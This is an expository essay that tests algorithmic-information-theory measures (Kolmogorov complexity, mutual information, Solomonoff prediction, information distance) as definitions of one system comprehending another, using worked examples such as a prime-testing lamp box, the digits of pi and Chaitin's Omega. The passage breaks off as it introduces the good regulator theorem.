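# Algorithmic Information Theory and the Definition of Comprehension Between Systems

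## What does algorithmic information theory measure, and how can it describe two systems?

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics, bordering on computer science, that measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, credits the definition to Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and others in the 1960s. They reached it separately. Solomonoff wanted a universal method of inductive inference, which he published in 1964 (Rathmanner and Hutter, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011). Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in an individual object without using probabilities. His 1965 paper, published in English as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), set the new algorithmic measure beside the existing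 combinatorial and probabilistic ones. Chaitin's first paper followed in 1966.

The theory can also measure how much one object helps to describe another. It might therefore give a precise meaning to the claim that one system, A, fully comprehends another, B. A could be a scientist or a program, and B a clock, a market or another mind.

The claim could mean at least four things, which a toy example can distinguish. Let B be a box with sixteen switches and one lamp, which lights exactly when the switches, read as a binary number, give a prime. A might be able to *describe* the box by producing a specification from which somebody could build it. A might be able to *predict* the box, using what has happened so far to say whether the lamp will light next. A might be able to *simulate* the box by translating any switch setting into a state of A's own, running, and translating the result back into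 "lit" or "dark". Or A might be able to *explain* the box by saying that the lamp lights only for primes and how the wiring makes it do so.

A person can easily have one of these abilities and lack another. An engineer with the correct wiring diagram can describe the box without noticing that it tests for primes. A clerk with a list of all 65,536 settings and the lamp's response to each can simulate the box without error, and may never have heard of prime numbers. A mathematician who has noticed the primes can account for the pattern without knowing how to draw the circuit.

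### Turning a system into a string

Program length is a property of strings of zeros and ones, so to apply the theory to A and B, we must first choose a string a to represent A and a string b to represent B. There are three natural ways to do this.

One way to describe B is to write down its rule, either as the program it runs or as its wiring diagram. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that returns the right value for every input. By that definition, the box has low complexity, because a program that tries out divisors fits into perhaps a few hundred bits, however the box is wired. But if the maker laid out the circuit haphazardly, recording the actual wiring might take 20,000 bits.

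Another way to describe B is to record its history. Rathmanner and Hutter treat any body of evidence as a history whose natural continuation one wants to predict. But a history reflects what happened to B as well as what B is. Suppose a visitor sets the switches 10,000 times by tossing coins. The full record is 170,000 bits long, of which 160,000 are the visitor's coin tosses, and almost certainly no program much shorter than those tosses can reproduce them. A record of the lamp alone is 10,000 bits long, and about a tenth of them are ones, because 6,542 of the 65,536 numbers are prime. For a sequence of n independent trials in which a one occurs with probability p, Grünwald and Vitányi give the complexity as roughly n·H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) and logarithms are to base 2, here and below. For the lamp record, that is about 4,700 bits. If the visitor had instead counted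 upwards from zero, a few hundred bits would have been enough to describe the full record.

The third way is to tabulate B's responses, one bit for each of the 65,536 settings. The table is attractive because it doesn't depend on the wiring or the visitor, but it grows quickly. If the lamp's response depended on the previous setting as well as the present one, the table would need more than four billion entries, and a system that accepts inputs of any length has no finite table. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that someone who can only query such a function can never confirm that a candidate program matches it, because they would have to check infinitely many inputs.

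The choice of string b to represent system B affects every later judgment about comprehension, even though A and B themselves stay the same. For example, the clerk with the list lacks nothing if b is the response table, but lacks most of 20,000 bits if b is the wiring diagram. If b is the full history, the clerk lacks the 160,000 bits of coin tosses, which no understanding of the box could supply. A must also be represented as a string, with the same three options, so a claim about two systems involves two such choices.

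Description corresponds roughly to the rule, prediction to the history, and simulation to the table. Explanation has no string of its own and is the hardest of the four to express in the theory's terms.

### The complexity of one string

Fix a universal computer U, the reference machine, which can run any program that any computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

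where l(p) is the length of the program p in bits, and U(p) = x means that U, given p, prints x and halts. Running time does not count, so a short program that takes a billion years is as good as one that takes a second. Grünwald and Vitányi use a version in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can always tell where a program ends. The convenience costs a little. To spell out a patternless string of n bits takes about n + 2 log n bits in this version, instead of n.

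Consider three strings, each a million bits long.

A program can print the first million bits of 010101… using only a loop and the number one million. Grünwald and Vitányi encode a number n in log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits, which is about 30 bits for a million. If the loop takes 200 bits on the reference machine, the string's complexity is at most 230 bits.

A fixed program can compute the binary digits of pi to any length, given another 30 bits to specify where to stop. If the program takes 1,000 bits, the complexity of the first million digits is at most 1,030 bits. Yet the digits show no obvious pattern, and someone who counted zeros and ones, or pairs and triples, would probably take them for coin tosses.

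For a million actual coin tosses, the program "print the following" must contain the whole string, so the shortest program that produces it is at most about 1,000,040 bits long, plus a small constant. With overwhelming probability, no substantially shorter program exists.

Claude Shannon's probabilistic information theory assigns information to a source, as an average over everything the source might emit, so it does not draw this distinction. If the source is a fair coin, all three strings have the same probability, 2^(−1,000,000), and the standard code uses a million bits for each.

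The statement about coin tosses follows from a counting argument. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1 programs shorter than n − k bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings of length n, fewer than one in 2^k of them can be shortened by more than k bits. This bound is one in 1,024 for k = 10 and about one in a million for k = 20. The million tosses therefore have a complexity of at least 999,980 bits with a probability above 99.9999 per cent.

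A box with sixteen switches and a lamp has 2^65,536 possible response tables. By this argument, fewer than one in 2^5,536 of them has a description shorter than 60,000 bits. For nearly every possible box, then, no rule is appreciably shorter than the table itself, and the clerk's list is about the best description anyone could have. Tables that can be described in a few hundred bits, like the table of primes, are very rare among all possible tables, although most of the boxes people build have tables of this kind.

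### What happens on a different machine

All these figures refer to a particular reference machine, and nothing in the definition says which. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C.

The proof runs an interpreter for one machine on the other. Let p be the shortest program that prints x on V. An interpreter written for U can read V's programs and carry them out, so placing it in front of p gives a program that prints x on U. This program is longer than p only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x, so K_U(x) cannot exceed K_V(x) by more than that length. An interpreter in the opposite direction proves the other half, and C is the length of the longer interpreter. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate this with LISP and Java, two ordinary programming languages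 with compilers between them.

The theorem guarantees only that large differences in complexity hold on every machine. Suppose C is 5,000 bits. Then the alternating string may have a complexity of 230 bits on one machine and as much as 5,230 on another, and it may even be more complex than the digits of pi. The coin tosses stay near a million bits on both machines. Grünwald and Vitányi accept this consequence and call the theory "inherently asymptotic", meaning that it can usefully describe how complexity grows along a family of lengthening strings, but the figure for a single string means little.

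This is a problem for comprehension, because people mostly ask about one A and one B. The lamp box's rule takes only a few hundred bits, which is less than the constant. One could even design a universal machine with a one-bit instruction that prints the box's entire response table, making the box about as simple as anything can be on that machine. This freedom to choose the machine to suit the box causes more serious problems for definitions of simulation. Switching between ordinary machines may erase a difference of a few hundred bits, but not one of hundreds of thousands.

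### Two strings at once

To bring in a second system, let the program read a string for free. The conditional complexity of b given a is

K(b|a) = min { l(p) : U(p, a) = b },

the length of the shortest program that prints b when a is supplied as input. If a simple computation turns a into b, K(b|a) is close to zero. If a is no help, K(b|a) is about K(b). Kolmogorov had comparisons of this kind in mind from early on. In a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote, he gives the example of a novel's translation into another language, and asks how much information it contains relative to the original. Shannon's theory has no good way to pose that question, since nobody can say what population of novels the book was drawn from.

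Let a be the results of a million coin tosses. If b is a with every bit flipped, a short fixed program can convert a into b, so K(b|a) is perhaps 50 bits, although K(b) is about a million. If b is the first half of a followed by 500,000 new tosses, K(b|a) is about 500,000 bits. If b is a million new tosses, knowing a doesn't help describe b, so K(b|a) is about a million bits.

The same counting argument applies here because, for a fixed a, each program still prints at most one string. So K(b|a) is less than n − k for fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit strings b. This bound holds however long a is, so a library of any size, fixed in advance, substantially shortens the descriptions of only a tiny fraction of possible targets.

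The two kinds of complexity fit together in the chain rule. Write K(a,b) for the length of the shortest program that prints both strings, as a pair. Then

K(a,b) = K(a) + K(b|a) + O(log n)

for strings of length up to n, where O(log n) stands for an error of at most some fixed multiple of log n. One direction is easy. A program for a, followed by a program that gets from a to b, yields the pair, so the left side cannot be much greater than the right.

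The proof of the other direction uses an idea from Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin. Let K(a,b) = m. Fewer than 2^(m+1) pairs have complexity m or less, and a machine can list them by running all programs of up to m bits in parallel. Suppose that about 2^s of the listed pairs have a as their first member. Given a, the position of b among those pairs identifies it and takes about s bits to state, so K(b|a) is at most about s. Since the whole list has fewer than 2^(m+1) entries, at most about 2^(m−s) strings can be the first member of as many pairs as a is. The position of a among those strings takes about m − s bits to state, so K(a) is at most about m − s. Adding the two bounds shows that K(a) + K(b|a) is at most about m, with a logarithmic error because the descriptions must also specify m and s.

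What a and b have in common is the saving from describing them together:

I(a:b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a,b).

This is their algorithmic mutual information. By the chain rule it equals K(b) − K(b|a), again up to a logarithmic term, so it is also the number of bits by which a shortens the description of b. For the three candidates above it is about a million, about 500,000 and about zero. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that b shortens the description of a by the same amount, but conditional complexity is not. If b is the first 1,000 of a's million tosses, then K(b|a) is a few dozen bits and K(a|b) is about 999,000, while I(a:b) and I(b:a) are both about 1,000.

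Two simple strings cannot share much information, even if each is easy to compute from the other. The digits of pi take about 1,030 bits to describe on their own and at most about 1,000 given the alternating string. Most of the saving comes from no longer having to state the length, one million. Kolmogorov illustrated mutual information with a map in his 1965 paper. He wrote that a map conveys a good deal about a region of the earth's surface, while the microstructure of the paper and ink has no relation to the microstructure of the ground. The map and the region are each enormously complex, and the information they share is modest by comparison.

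The chain rule has a logarithmic error when it conditions on a itself. Grünwald and Vitányi report that the rule holds to within a constant if one conditions instead on the shortest program for a. That program contains slightly more information than the string it prints, because its length is K(a), and no general method can compute K(a) from a.

### Why nobody can compute K

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, we could use it to write a search program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is at least m. Suppose the search program is 1,000 bits long in total and m is 2,000. Stating m takes at most 22 bits, so 1,022 bits are enough to print a string that, by construction, no program shorter than 2,000 bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the search program were longer, a larger m would lead to the same contradiction. The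 argument is related to the paradox about "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in fewer than twenty words. Chaitin extended this reasoning to show a limit on what a formal system can prove about complexity.

We can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel, giving each a little more time on every round, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate never rises, and after some finite time it equals K(x). But we can't tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x.

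The same holds for K(b|a), so comprehension is harder to rule out than to demonstrate. A short program that turns a into b is enough to show that A's string nearly determines B's. Showing the opposite requires ruling out every short program, including those that have not finished running, and there is no general procedure for doing so.

In practice, people estimate an upper bound on K by compressing a string with a program such as gzip and adding a constant for the decompressor to the size of the compressed file. Grünwald and Vitányi note that for many compressors the result is close to K on most strings of interest, but it can be far too high on particular strings. For example, gzip works by finding repeated passages, and the first million binary digits of pi contain no useful ones. The compressed file would therefore be about a million bits long, even though the string's complexity is around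 a thousand bits.

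## Is comprehending something the same as having a short description of it?

Gregory Chaitin holds that comprehending something is the same as having a short description of it. *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity* (Chaitin, 2002) treats a scientific theory as a computer program and the observations as its output. Both are strings of bits, so we can compare their lengths, and the theory explains the observations only if it is shorter than they are. In his book *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, he writes, "To comprehend is to compress!" Critics dispute that the two are identical, and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has since defended the view in another form.

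The theory has to be shorter than the data because a theory of the same length always exists. It consists of the instruction "print the following" and then the data. Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, says that such a theory doesn't count. Since all data have one, it can't separate what we comprehend from what we don't. The clerk with the list of 65,536 lamp responses has a theory of this kind.

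### Leibniz's ink spots

Chaitin traces the idea to Gottfried Leibniz's *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686. Leibniz imagined somebody making random ink spots on a sheet of paper, and remarked that some equation always passes through all of them. Since even random spots follow some rule, an arrangement counts as lawful only if its rule is simple.

Suppose there are twenty points on a graph, no two directly above one another. A polynomial with twenty coefficients can pass through all of them, but the equation takes about as long to write down as the heights of the points. If the points lie on a parabola, three coefficients are enough, even for 20,000 points.

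In 1932, the mathematician Hermann Weyl observed that the notion of a law becomes empty if laws may be as complicated as we like, and asked how to measure the complication. Chaitin (2006) notes in *The Halting Probability Omega* that the size of an equation is a poor measure. His contribution was to count the bits of a program instead. The count still depends on the programming language. Chaitin assumes in his theory that this hardly matters, but he lists this as a hidden assumption and calls it debatable.

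### The definition applied

The thesis yields a definition that we can test:

A comprehends b if A holds a program p such that U(p) = b and l(p) is much smaller than l(b).

Chaitin sets no threshold for "much smaller". He treats comprehension as a matter of degree, measured by the amount of compression, so a natural score is the fraction of bits saved, 1 − l(p)/l(b). The score depends on the program that A actually has, so a shorter program that nobody has found does not raise it.

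A table of the position of Mars in the sky on every day for a century, with two angles a day at 20 bits each, contains about 1,460,000 bits. A program that computes the table from the law of gravitation might need 5,000 bits for the calculation and about 3,000 for the masses, starting positions and velocities of the Sun and planets. That program would be more than 99 per cent shorter than the table. Real observations also contain errors, which no law of motion compresses. A table covering two centuries would be twice as long, but the program would hardly change.

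Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension*, uses planetary motion to argue that science as a whole advances by compression. The equations of general relativity seem longer than Newton's, but he argues that they are shorter than Newton's equations plus all the corrections those need, for example to get the orbit of Mercury right. He doesn't count the bits, and for the planets alone I would not expect the count to favour Einstein. Newton's theory underestimates the slow turning of Mercury's orbit by about 43 arcseconds a century. One extra line that turns the orbit by that amount, with similar lines for the other planets, probably takes fewer bits than the mathematics of curved spacetime. General relativity becomes the shorter theory only when the data also include such things as the bending of starlight by the Sun.

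The digits of pi give a clearer result. With the figures assumed earlier, a program of about 1,030 bits prints the first million binary digits, which saves 99.9 per cent. A person who sees only noise in the digits has no such program and so, under the definition, does not comprehend them, which is correct. *LT²C²*, a paper on a psychological measure of complexity, makes the same point with only the first 40 binary digits, which it calls highly compressible although people fail to find the regularity. On the machine assumed here, those 40 digits are not compressible, since printing them outright takes far fewer bits than the 1,000-bit program that computes them. The definition therefore has the odd consequence that a mathematician with the program comprehends the first million digits of pi but not the first 40.

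Chaitin's number Omega is the opposite case. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, on a machine that can tell where a program ends. Omega is the probability that the program eventually halts:

Ω = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p that halt.

Omega's definition fits on one line, but no theory much shorter than its bits can produce them. To see why, suppose we have the first N bits of Omega. We run all programs in parallel, and whenever a program of length l halts, we add 2^(−l) to a running total. Eventually the total reaches the number given by those N bits. After that, no further program of N bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2^(−N) and push the total above Omega. We then know every output that a program of up to N bits can produce, so we can print a string that is not among them, which must have a complexity above N.

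If the routine for doing all this takes 500 bits, then any program that computes the first N bits of Omega must be longer than N − 500 bits. Otherwise the program and the routine together would print the string in N bits or fewer. A program that computes the first million bits of Omega can therefore be at most about 500 bits, or 0.05 per cent, shorter than those bits themselves. Chaitin similarly proves that a mathematical theory with N bits of axioms can settle only about N bits of Omega.

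Nobody comprehends the first million bits of Omega under this definition. That seems right if comprehending them means being able to say what they are and why each is a one or a zero. But a reader who has followed the last two paragraphs knows what the bits encode and why they have no pattern, and most people would call that understanding something about them. The definition can count that as comprehension only if we change b from the bits to something else, such as the one-line formula.

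### Why should shortness matter?

Shortness matters partly because very few strings have a description much shorter than themselves, as a counting argument shows. Suppose somebody fixes a programming language, then collects data, and then finds a program that outputs the data and is 100 bits shorter than it. The chance that random data would allow this is less than 1 in 2^100, so the data must contain some regularity. The language has to be fixed first because somebody could otherwise tailor it to the data, as with the lamp box.

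A regularity in past data is of interest mainly if it continues, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction is more useful here. It uses every program that agrees with the data so far and gives a program of length l the weight 2^(−l), so shorter programs count for more. Let M(x) be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1 and M(x0)/M(x) to it being 0.

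Suppose that a program of K bits generates the sequence. Because this program always agrees with the data, M never falls below 2^(−K). M starts no higher than one and at least halves each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most K times. A predictor that always chooses the more likely bit therefore makes at most K mistakes. A program of about 1,000 bits can generate the digits of pi, so the predictor would make at most about 1,000 mistakes in the endless sequence, even though its input doesn't identify the digits as those of pi.

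Solomonoff's bound extends this to sources that involve chance. If the source emits bits with probabilities μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities, then

Σ E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

apart from a constant that depends on the reference machine. Here M_t and μ_t are the probabilities that the predictor and the source give to a one at step t, E is the average over what the source may emit, and the sum runs over all steps. For a source of 1,000 bits the total expected squared error is about 350 at most. Since the sum has infinitely many terms, the errors must shrink towards zero.

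The bound assumes that some program computes the source's probabilities. It also assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, since no program can calculate M exactly. It limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so a long run of good predictions doesn't guarantee that the next one will be good.

Nor does the argument show that the world is more likely to run on a short program, because it works for any system of weights. If the true program has weight w, the predictor makes at most log(1/w) mistakes, so someone who gave a long program a large weight would do very well in a world that ran on it. The reason to use 2^(−l) is that the weights cannot add up to more than one, so only a few programs can have large ones, and no computable way of assigning weights beats this one by more than a constant factor. Favouring short programs is a safe bet for someone who doesn't know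 which world they are in. Chaitin similarly writes that the emphasis on simplicity in physics may reflect the human mind more than the universe.

The bound also supports Chaitin's thesis less than it seems to, because the predictor never selects a single theory. It combines the predictions of many weighted theories, including many that are nearly as long as the data. Rathmanner and Hutter, who argue for Solomonoff's method, accept this. They grant that people find models satisfying, but hold that only the predictions matter for making decisions. So the bound justifies giving short programs extra weight in prediction, but it doesn't establish whether someone who has one of those programs understands anything as a result.

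### Rules without exceptions

A short program can still be an unsatisfying explanation. If the lamp box tests for primes but gives the wrong answer at three of its settings, the description "Lit for primes, except at these three settings" is only 48 bits longer than the plain rule, so it is nearly as good by Chaitin's measure.

To rule out such descriptions, José Hernández-Orallo defined comprehension using a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that admits only descriptions whose rule covers all of the data, with no listed exceptions. He did this in work with Minaya-Collado in 1998 and again in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2000). "Print the following" is excluded because it only lists the data.

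Whether the stricter demand is an improvement depends on where the exceptions come from. Newton's theory with an extra line for Mercury is a rule with an exception, and that exception was due to a deeper law. It is therefore right not to count the patched theory as comprehension, even if it is shorter. But if the lamp box gives three wrong answers because of three bad solder joints, there is no deeper rule to find, and an engineer who says "primes, with three faults" has understood the box as well as anyone can.

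The demand is useful in testing, because test questions are short. For the series a, d, g, j, the shortest program on most machines probably just prints the four letters, which gives no fifth. Once we exclude lists, the shortest description is the rule "move forward three letters", and the answer is m. Hernández-Orallo built his comprehension test, or C-test, from letter series like this and rated each one's difficulty by a version of complexity that also counts running time. The series above has a difficulty of 9, and the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. The answer to the second is g, because it interleaves letters that go forward by two with letters that go back by one.

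Hernández-Orallo (2020) recalls in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* that he wanted a graded measure that didn't take humans as its reference, and admits that few people have adopted such tests. One difficulty is that a right answer is only indirect evidence of comprehension. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) point out in *Measuring universal intelligence* that fairly simple, specialised programs can cheat on ordinary intelligence tests. The C-test requires the same sort of answer, so a program written only to continue letter series might do well on it and comprehend nothing else.

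### Measuring simple rules

Zenil applies the thesis to elementary cellular automata, which are about the simplest programs that draw pictures. Each one starts from a row of black and white cells and produces more rows beneath it. The colour of a new cell depends only on the three cells above it. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits specify the rule, and there are 256 rules.

Some rules need fewer than eight entries. Rule 255 turns every pattern black, so a single line with wildcards in place of the three cells replaces the whole table. Rule 170 copies the cell to the upper right and needs two lines. Rule 30, whose pictures look random, needs six. Zenil uses the length of the shortened rule as an upper bound on complexity, and reports that rules with more complex pictures generally have longer ones. An older measure, Langton's lambda, is the proportion of patterns that turn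 black. It tracks the complexity of the pictures less well. For example, rules 170 and 30 both score one half.

He also measured the pictures themselves, running every rule for 100 steps from a random first row. LZW, a compression method like gzip, barely separated the rules. His own method cuts a picture into small blocks and rates a block as simple if many small, randomly chosen programs produce it. It rated the random-looking pictures as more complex than those with intricate structures, but it failed to separate the two simplest classes.

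These results reveal less about comprehension than Zenil's title suggests. Anyone who knows the rule can regenerate the picture from the eight bits that specify the rule, the first row and the number of steps. Under the strict definition of complexity, the choice of rule can therefore change the picture's complexity by only about eight bits, far less than the constant that comes with the choice of reference machine. The measurements on pictures show how much regularity a particular method can find without knowing the rule, which is useful to know about an observer, but they don't measure the length of the shortest program.

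All of these proposals grade a description of b. A matters only as the owner of that description, and the string a doesn't appear in the definition. An astronomer who worked out the program for Mars gets the same score as a memory stick with a copy of it, because both hold the same 8,000 bits. The proposals also leave unclear what it means to hold a program. If the program appears somewhere in a billion bits of a, about 30 more bits are enough to specify where it starts. But a might instead contain the program in scrambled form, or only a textbook from which a short calculation would recover it. The definition doesn't determine whether A holds the program in those cases, because it compares b only with p, not with a.

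## Can comprehension be measured by how much one system tells about another?

Conditional complexity lets us bring a into the definition, because K(b|a) measures how much of b is missing from A:

A fully comprehends B, to within c bits, if K(b|a) ≤ c.

If A lacks more than c bits, its comprehension is partial, and we can measure it by the shared fraction:

shared fraction = 1 − K(b|a)/K(b).

Conditional complexity is a standard concept, but both formulas were constructed for this report. *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* (Abrahão and Zenil, 2021) contains the nearest published formula, a condition used to define what it means for one system to observe another.

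The allowance c covers the fixed number of bits needed to get b out of a. It depends on the reference machine and is never quite zero, since even copying takes a short program. The allowance lets us decide cases that Chaitin's definition left open. Suppose a contains, in scrambled form, the 8,000-bit program for the table of Mars's positions, and 200 bits are enough to unscramble it. If no shorter program for the table exists, K(b|a) is at most about 200 bits, so the shared fraction is at least about 97.5 per cent.

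As an example of partial comprehension, let A be a technician and B the control unit of a pump, with K(a) = 5,000 bits, K(b) = 1,000 bits and 600 bits in common. (A real technician would be far more complex, but small numbers are easier to follow.) If we ignore logarithmic terms, K(b|a) is 400 bits, so the technician's shared fraction is 600/1,000, or 60 per cent. K(a|b) is 4,400 bits, so the control unit's shared fraction is 600/5,000, or 12 per cent.

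These percentages differ only because the technician is more complex than the control unit. Mutual information is symmetric, so the 600 bits count equally in both directions, and two equally complex systems must have equal shared fractions. Suppose a detective has spent ten years studying a stranger who has never heard of her. If the two are about equally complex, the formula implies that the stranger comprehends the detective about as well as she comprehends him. The formula therefore misses the ordinary sense of comprehension, in which she can comprehend him without his comprehending her.

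Symmetry is an advantage if we want to know how alike two things are. In 1998, Charles Bennett, Péter Gács, Ming Li, Paul Vitányi and Wojciech Zurek introduced the information distance between two strings. Up to a logarithmic term, it is the length of the shortest program that can turn either string into the other, and it equals the larger of the two conditional complexities:

max { K(b|a), K(a|b) }.

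The technician and the control unit are 4,400 bits apart. If the technician learns the missing 400 bits, her shared fraction rises to 100 per cent, but the distance stays at 4,400 because the control unit still lacks everything else she knows. A second control unit of the same make would be at a distance of almost zero from the first without comprehending anything. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes a rescaled version of this distance that people compute with ordinary compressors. It divides the extra bits needed to compress the two strings together by the compressed size of the larger one. With a perfect compressor, the technician and the control unit would score 0.88 before she learns the missing bits, where zero means identical and one means nothing in common.

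### Archives, photographs and split strings

Suppose an archive A stores b, the lamp box's 20,000-bit wiring diagram, verbatim among a billion other bits. A program of about 100 bits can find b in A and copy it, so the shared fraction is above 99 per cent. By this measure, the archive fully comprehends the box and the subject of every other document it holds. The same would be true if the diagram were encrypted with a short key, however long decryption took. The measure also implies that an object such as a stone fully comprehends itself.

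The archive makes comprehension possible for somebody who reads it. But in that case K(b|a) measures the information available in A, which may be necessary for comprehension but is not sufficient.

A photograph is a less obvious case. A picture of a clock's face contains almost no information about its gears, so the shared fraction is low if b describes the mechanism. If b describes the clock's appearance, the photograph is another archive. But suppose A is a sharp photograph of a circuit board, and b is the board's 20,000 bits of wiring. Extracting the wiring from the picture requires a program of perhaps 8,000 bits that can recognise tracks and components. K(b|a) is then about 8,000 bits, and the shared fraction is 60 per cent.

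Now suppose the photograph shows a hundred boards, each wired haphazardly in its own way, and b describes all of them. K(b) is about two million bits, but the same recognition program works for every board, so the shared fraction rises to 99.6 per cent. The score improves because the program's fixed length is now a smaller part of K(b), even though the larger picture involves no better understanding of circuits.

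A as a whole can also contain information that is absent from each of its parts. Let b and r be independent strings of 1,000 coin tosses each, and let s be a string with a one wherever b and r differ and a zero wherever they agree. If b begins 1011 and r begins 0110, then s begins 1101. The string r shares nothing with b because the tosses were independent, and s shares nothing with b because r determines at random whether each bit of b is flipped. But anyone who has both r and s can recover b by writing a one wherever they differ and a zero wherever they agree. Ruffini uses the same construction in another context.

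The shared fraction is therefore about zero for r, about zero for s, and nearly 100 per cent for the two together. If a company keeps r in one office and s in another, neither office has any information about B, and perhaps nobody knows that the files belong together. Under the relational definition, the company still fully comprehends B, because a short program can combine the files, even if nobody ever runs it. Searching A piece by piece can therefore miss its knowledge of B, since every piece may look empty.

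### Electrons and observers

The physicist Carlo Rovelli holds that any system can observe any other, and that one system has information about another if the two are correlated. Asher Peres objected that the two electrons in the ground state of a helium atom are correlated, but nobody would say that either measures the other.

The objection applies to the relational definition as well. A single electron's spin gives one bit, which is too little for the theory to apply. But suppose we measure both electrons' spins, along the same direction, in each of a million helium atoms, and record the results as two strings of bits, with one electron from each atom in each string. The two spins in an atom are always opposite, so flipping every bit in either string produces the other. By this definition, each set of electrons fully comprehends the other.

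Grinbaum (2019), in *Quantum observer and Kolmogorov complexity*, quotes both physicists and looks for a definition of an observer that doesn't depend on human beings. He argues that every observer, whatever else it does, has to keep track of which system it is observing, so he defines an observer as a system identification algorithm. The algorithm goes along an imaginary tape that lists all degrees of freedom, meaning the independent parameters that fix the state of things, and marks the ones that belong to B. Apart from the usual constant, the algorithm's complexity, K(a), doesn't depend on whether the observer is made of flesh or silicon.

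Grinbaum then calls B quantum with respect to A if K(b) < K(a). In that case, A can describe all of B's degrees of freedom. Otherwise B is classical with respect to A, and A has to leave some of them out. He suggests that this may explain why we never see a cat or another person as a quantum system, since they are about as complex as we are. The definition favours Peres in the case of helium, because if the two electrons are equally complex, neither can fully describe the other.

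However, the definition also covers many things that comprehend nothing. Grinbaum proposes that a fullerene, a hollow molecule of sixty carbon atoms, could observe photons. In experiments he cites, such a molecule absorbed up to ten photons of a certain wavelength before it broke up. He conjectures that a sensitive calorimeter would register a sudden release of heat once the molecule could store no more information, and he offers this as a test of whether a given system can be an observer.

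The condition K(b) < K(a) also compares only the sizes of A and B. The technician with 5,000 bits and the pump's control unit with 1,000 would satisfy it even if they shared no information. It concerns A's capacity, whereas the relational definition concerns the information A has about B. Grinbaum (2015), in *Quantum theory as a critical regime of language dynamics*, defines an observer by capacity alone, as a set of strings whose complexity lies below a threshold. The threshold represents the length of the observer's memory, and the strings need not refer to any system.

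His condition for several observers to agree is more useful here, because the relational definition takes b for granted. Two observers who draw the boundary of B differently will write down different strings. Let observers 1 to i each write down an identification of B, and join the results into one long string, α_i. Grinbaum requires that

K(α_i)/i → 0 as i grows,

so that the average number of bits per observer becomes negligible. If a million observers all write the same 1,000 bits, the joint string has a complexity of little more than 1,000, or about a thousandth of a bit each. If every observer adds five random bits of their own, the average never falls below about five and the condition fails.

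Grinbaum concludes that the complexity of the joint string can grow no faster than the logarithm of i, but his condition also allows growth proportional to the square root of i. His main conclusion still holds, that a system can count as an "element of reality" only relative to a class of observers who are not very different from one another. This gives a sense in which many observers can have the same b in view. But a limit over infinitely many observers can't settle a dispute between two, and agreement doesn't show that observers are right, since copies of the same mistaken catalogue would agree perfectly.

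### When behaviour is emergent for one observer and not another

Abrahão and Zenil include both A's prior knowledge and what A has found out about B. They consider deterministic systems that pass through a finite set of states in discrete steps. An observer is one of these systems that computes with a string w, which it obtains by observing, and a formal theory, which it has from the start. When A observes B, B changes A by supplying w, and A changes B's next state.

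Under their condition, A has observed a stretch of B's history if

K(history of B | w, history of A) ≤ c,

where c depends on A but not on B. The history of B must include its first state after the disturbance. Otherwise A might have all the information about B as it was and too little about what the act of observing did to it. This is the relational definition, with a stretch of history as b.

Abrahão and Zenil then consider B's future behaviour. They call it emergent for A if describing it, given everything A has, takes more bits than a fixed allowance. The allowance covers differences between measures of complexity, errors of observation and the resources needed to process the information. Emergent behaviour is thus behaviour that A does not comprehend in the relational sense. They call this observer-dependent emergence, because another observer may have the bits that A lacks.

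They illustrate the role of prior knowledge with the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the axioms are consistent, their consistency cannot be proved from them alone, so an observer who has nothing else will search forever for a proof. A second observer, who also has the statement that they are consistent as an axiom, finds a proof at once.

This second observer, though, can prove the statement only because somebody wrote it into the theory. Abrahão and Zenil show that whenever A lacks only a finite amount of information, one can likewise encode the missing bits as new axioms, and the behaviour stops being emergent. The definition does not distinguish a new theory that explains the behaviour from one that simply lists it, as the archive does.

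The distinction matters to Abrahão and Zenil's disagreement with the philosopher Mark Bedau. Bedau calls a large-scale pattern weakly emergent if it can be derived from a system's underlying rules only by simulating the system, and he holds that whether a pattern is weakly emergent doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Abrahão and Zenil reply that an observer with a suitable theory can compute the pattern without a simulation. If the theory already contains the pattern, Bedau could fairly answer that the observer has looked it up rather than derived it.

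Some systems eventually exceed what any observer can account for. Suppose B has 8-bit states and passes through them in an order without any pattern. After 10,000 steps, its history has a complexity of about 80,000 bits. An observer who acquires 16,000 bits of new axioms can account for 2,000 more steps and then falls behind again. Abrahão and Zenil call a system asymptotically observer-independent in its emergence if, for any observer and any allowance, there is a time after which its behaviour is emergent for that observer.

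### Does it help to require that A uses what it has?

The archive and the electrons contain information about B but don't use it. Perhaps A must also use the information, for instance to control B. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

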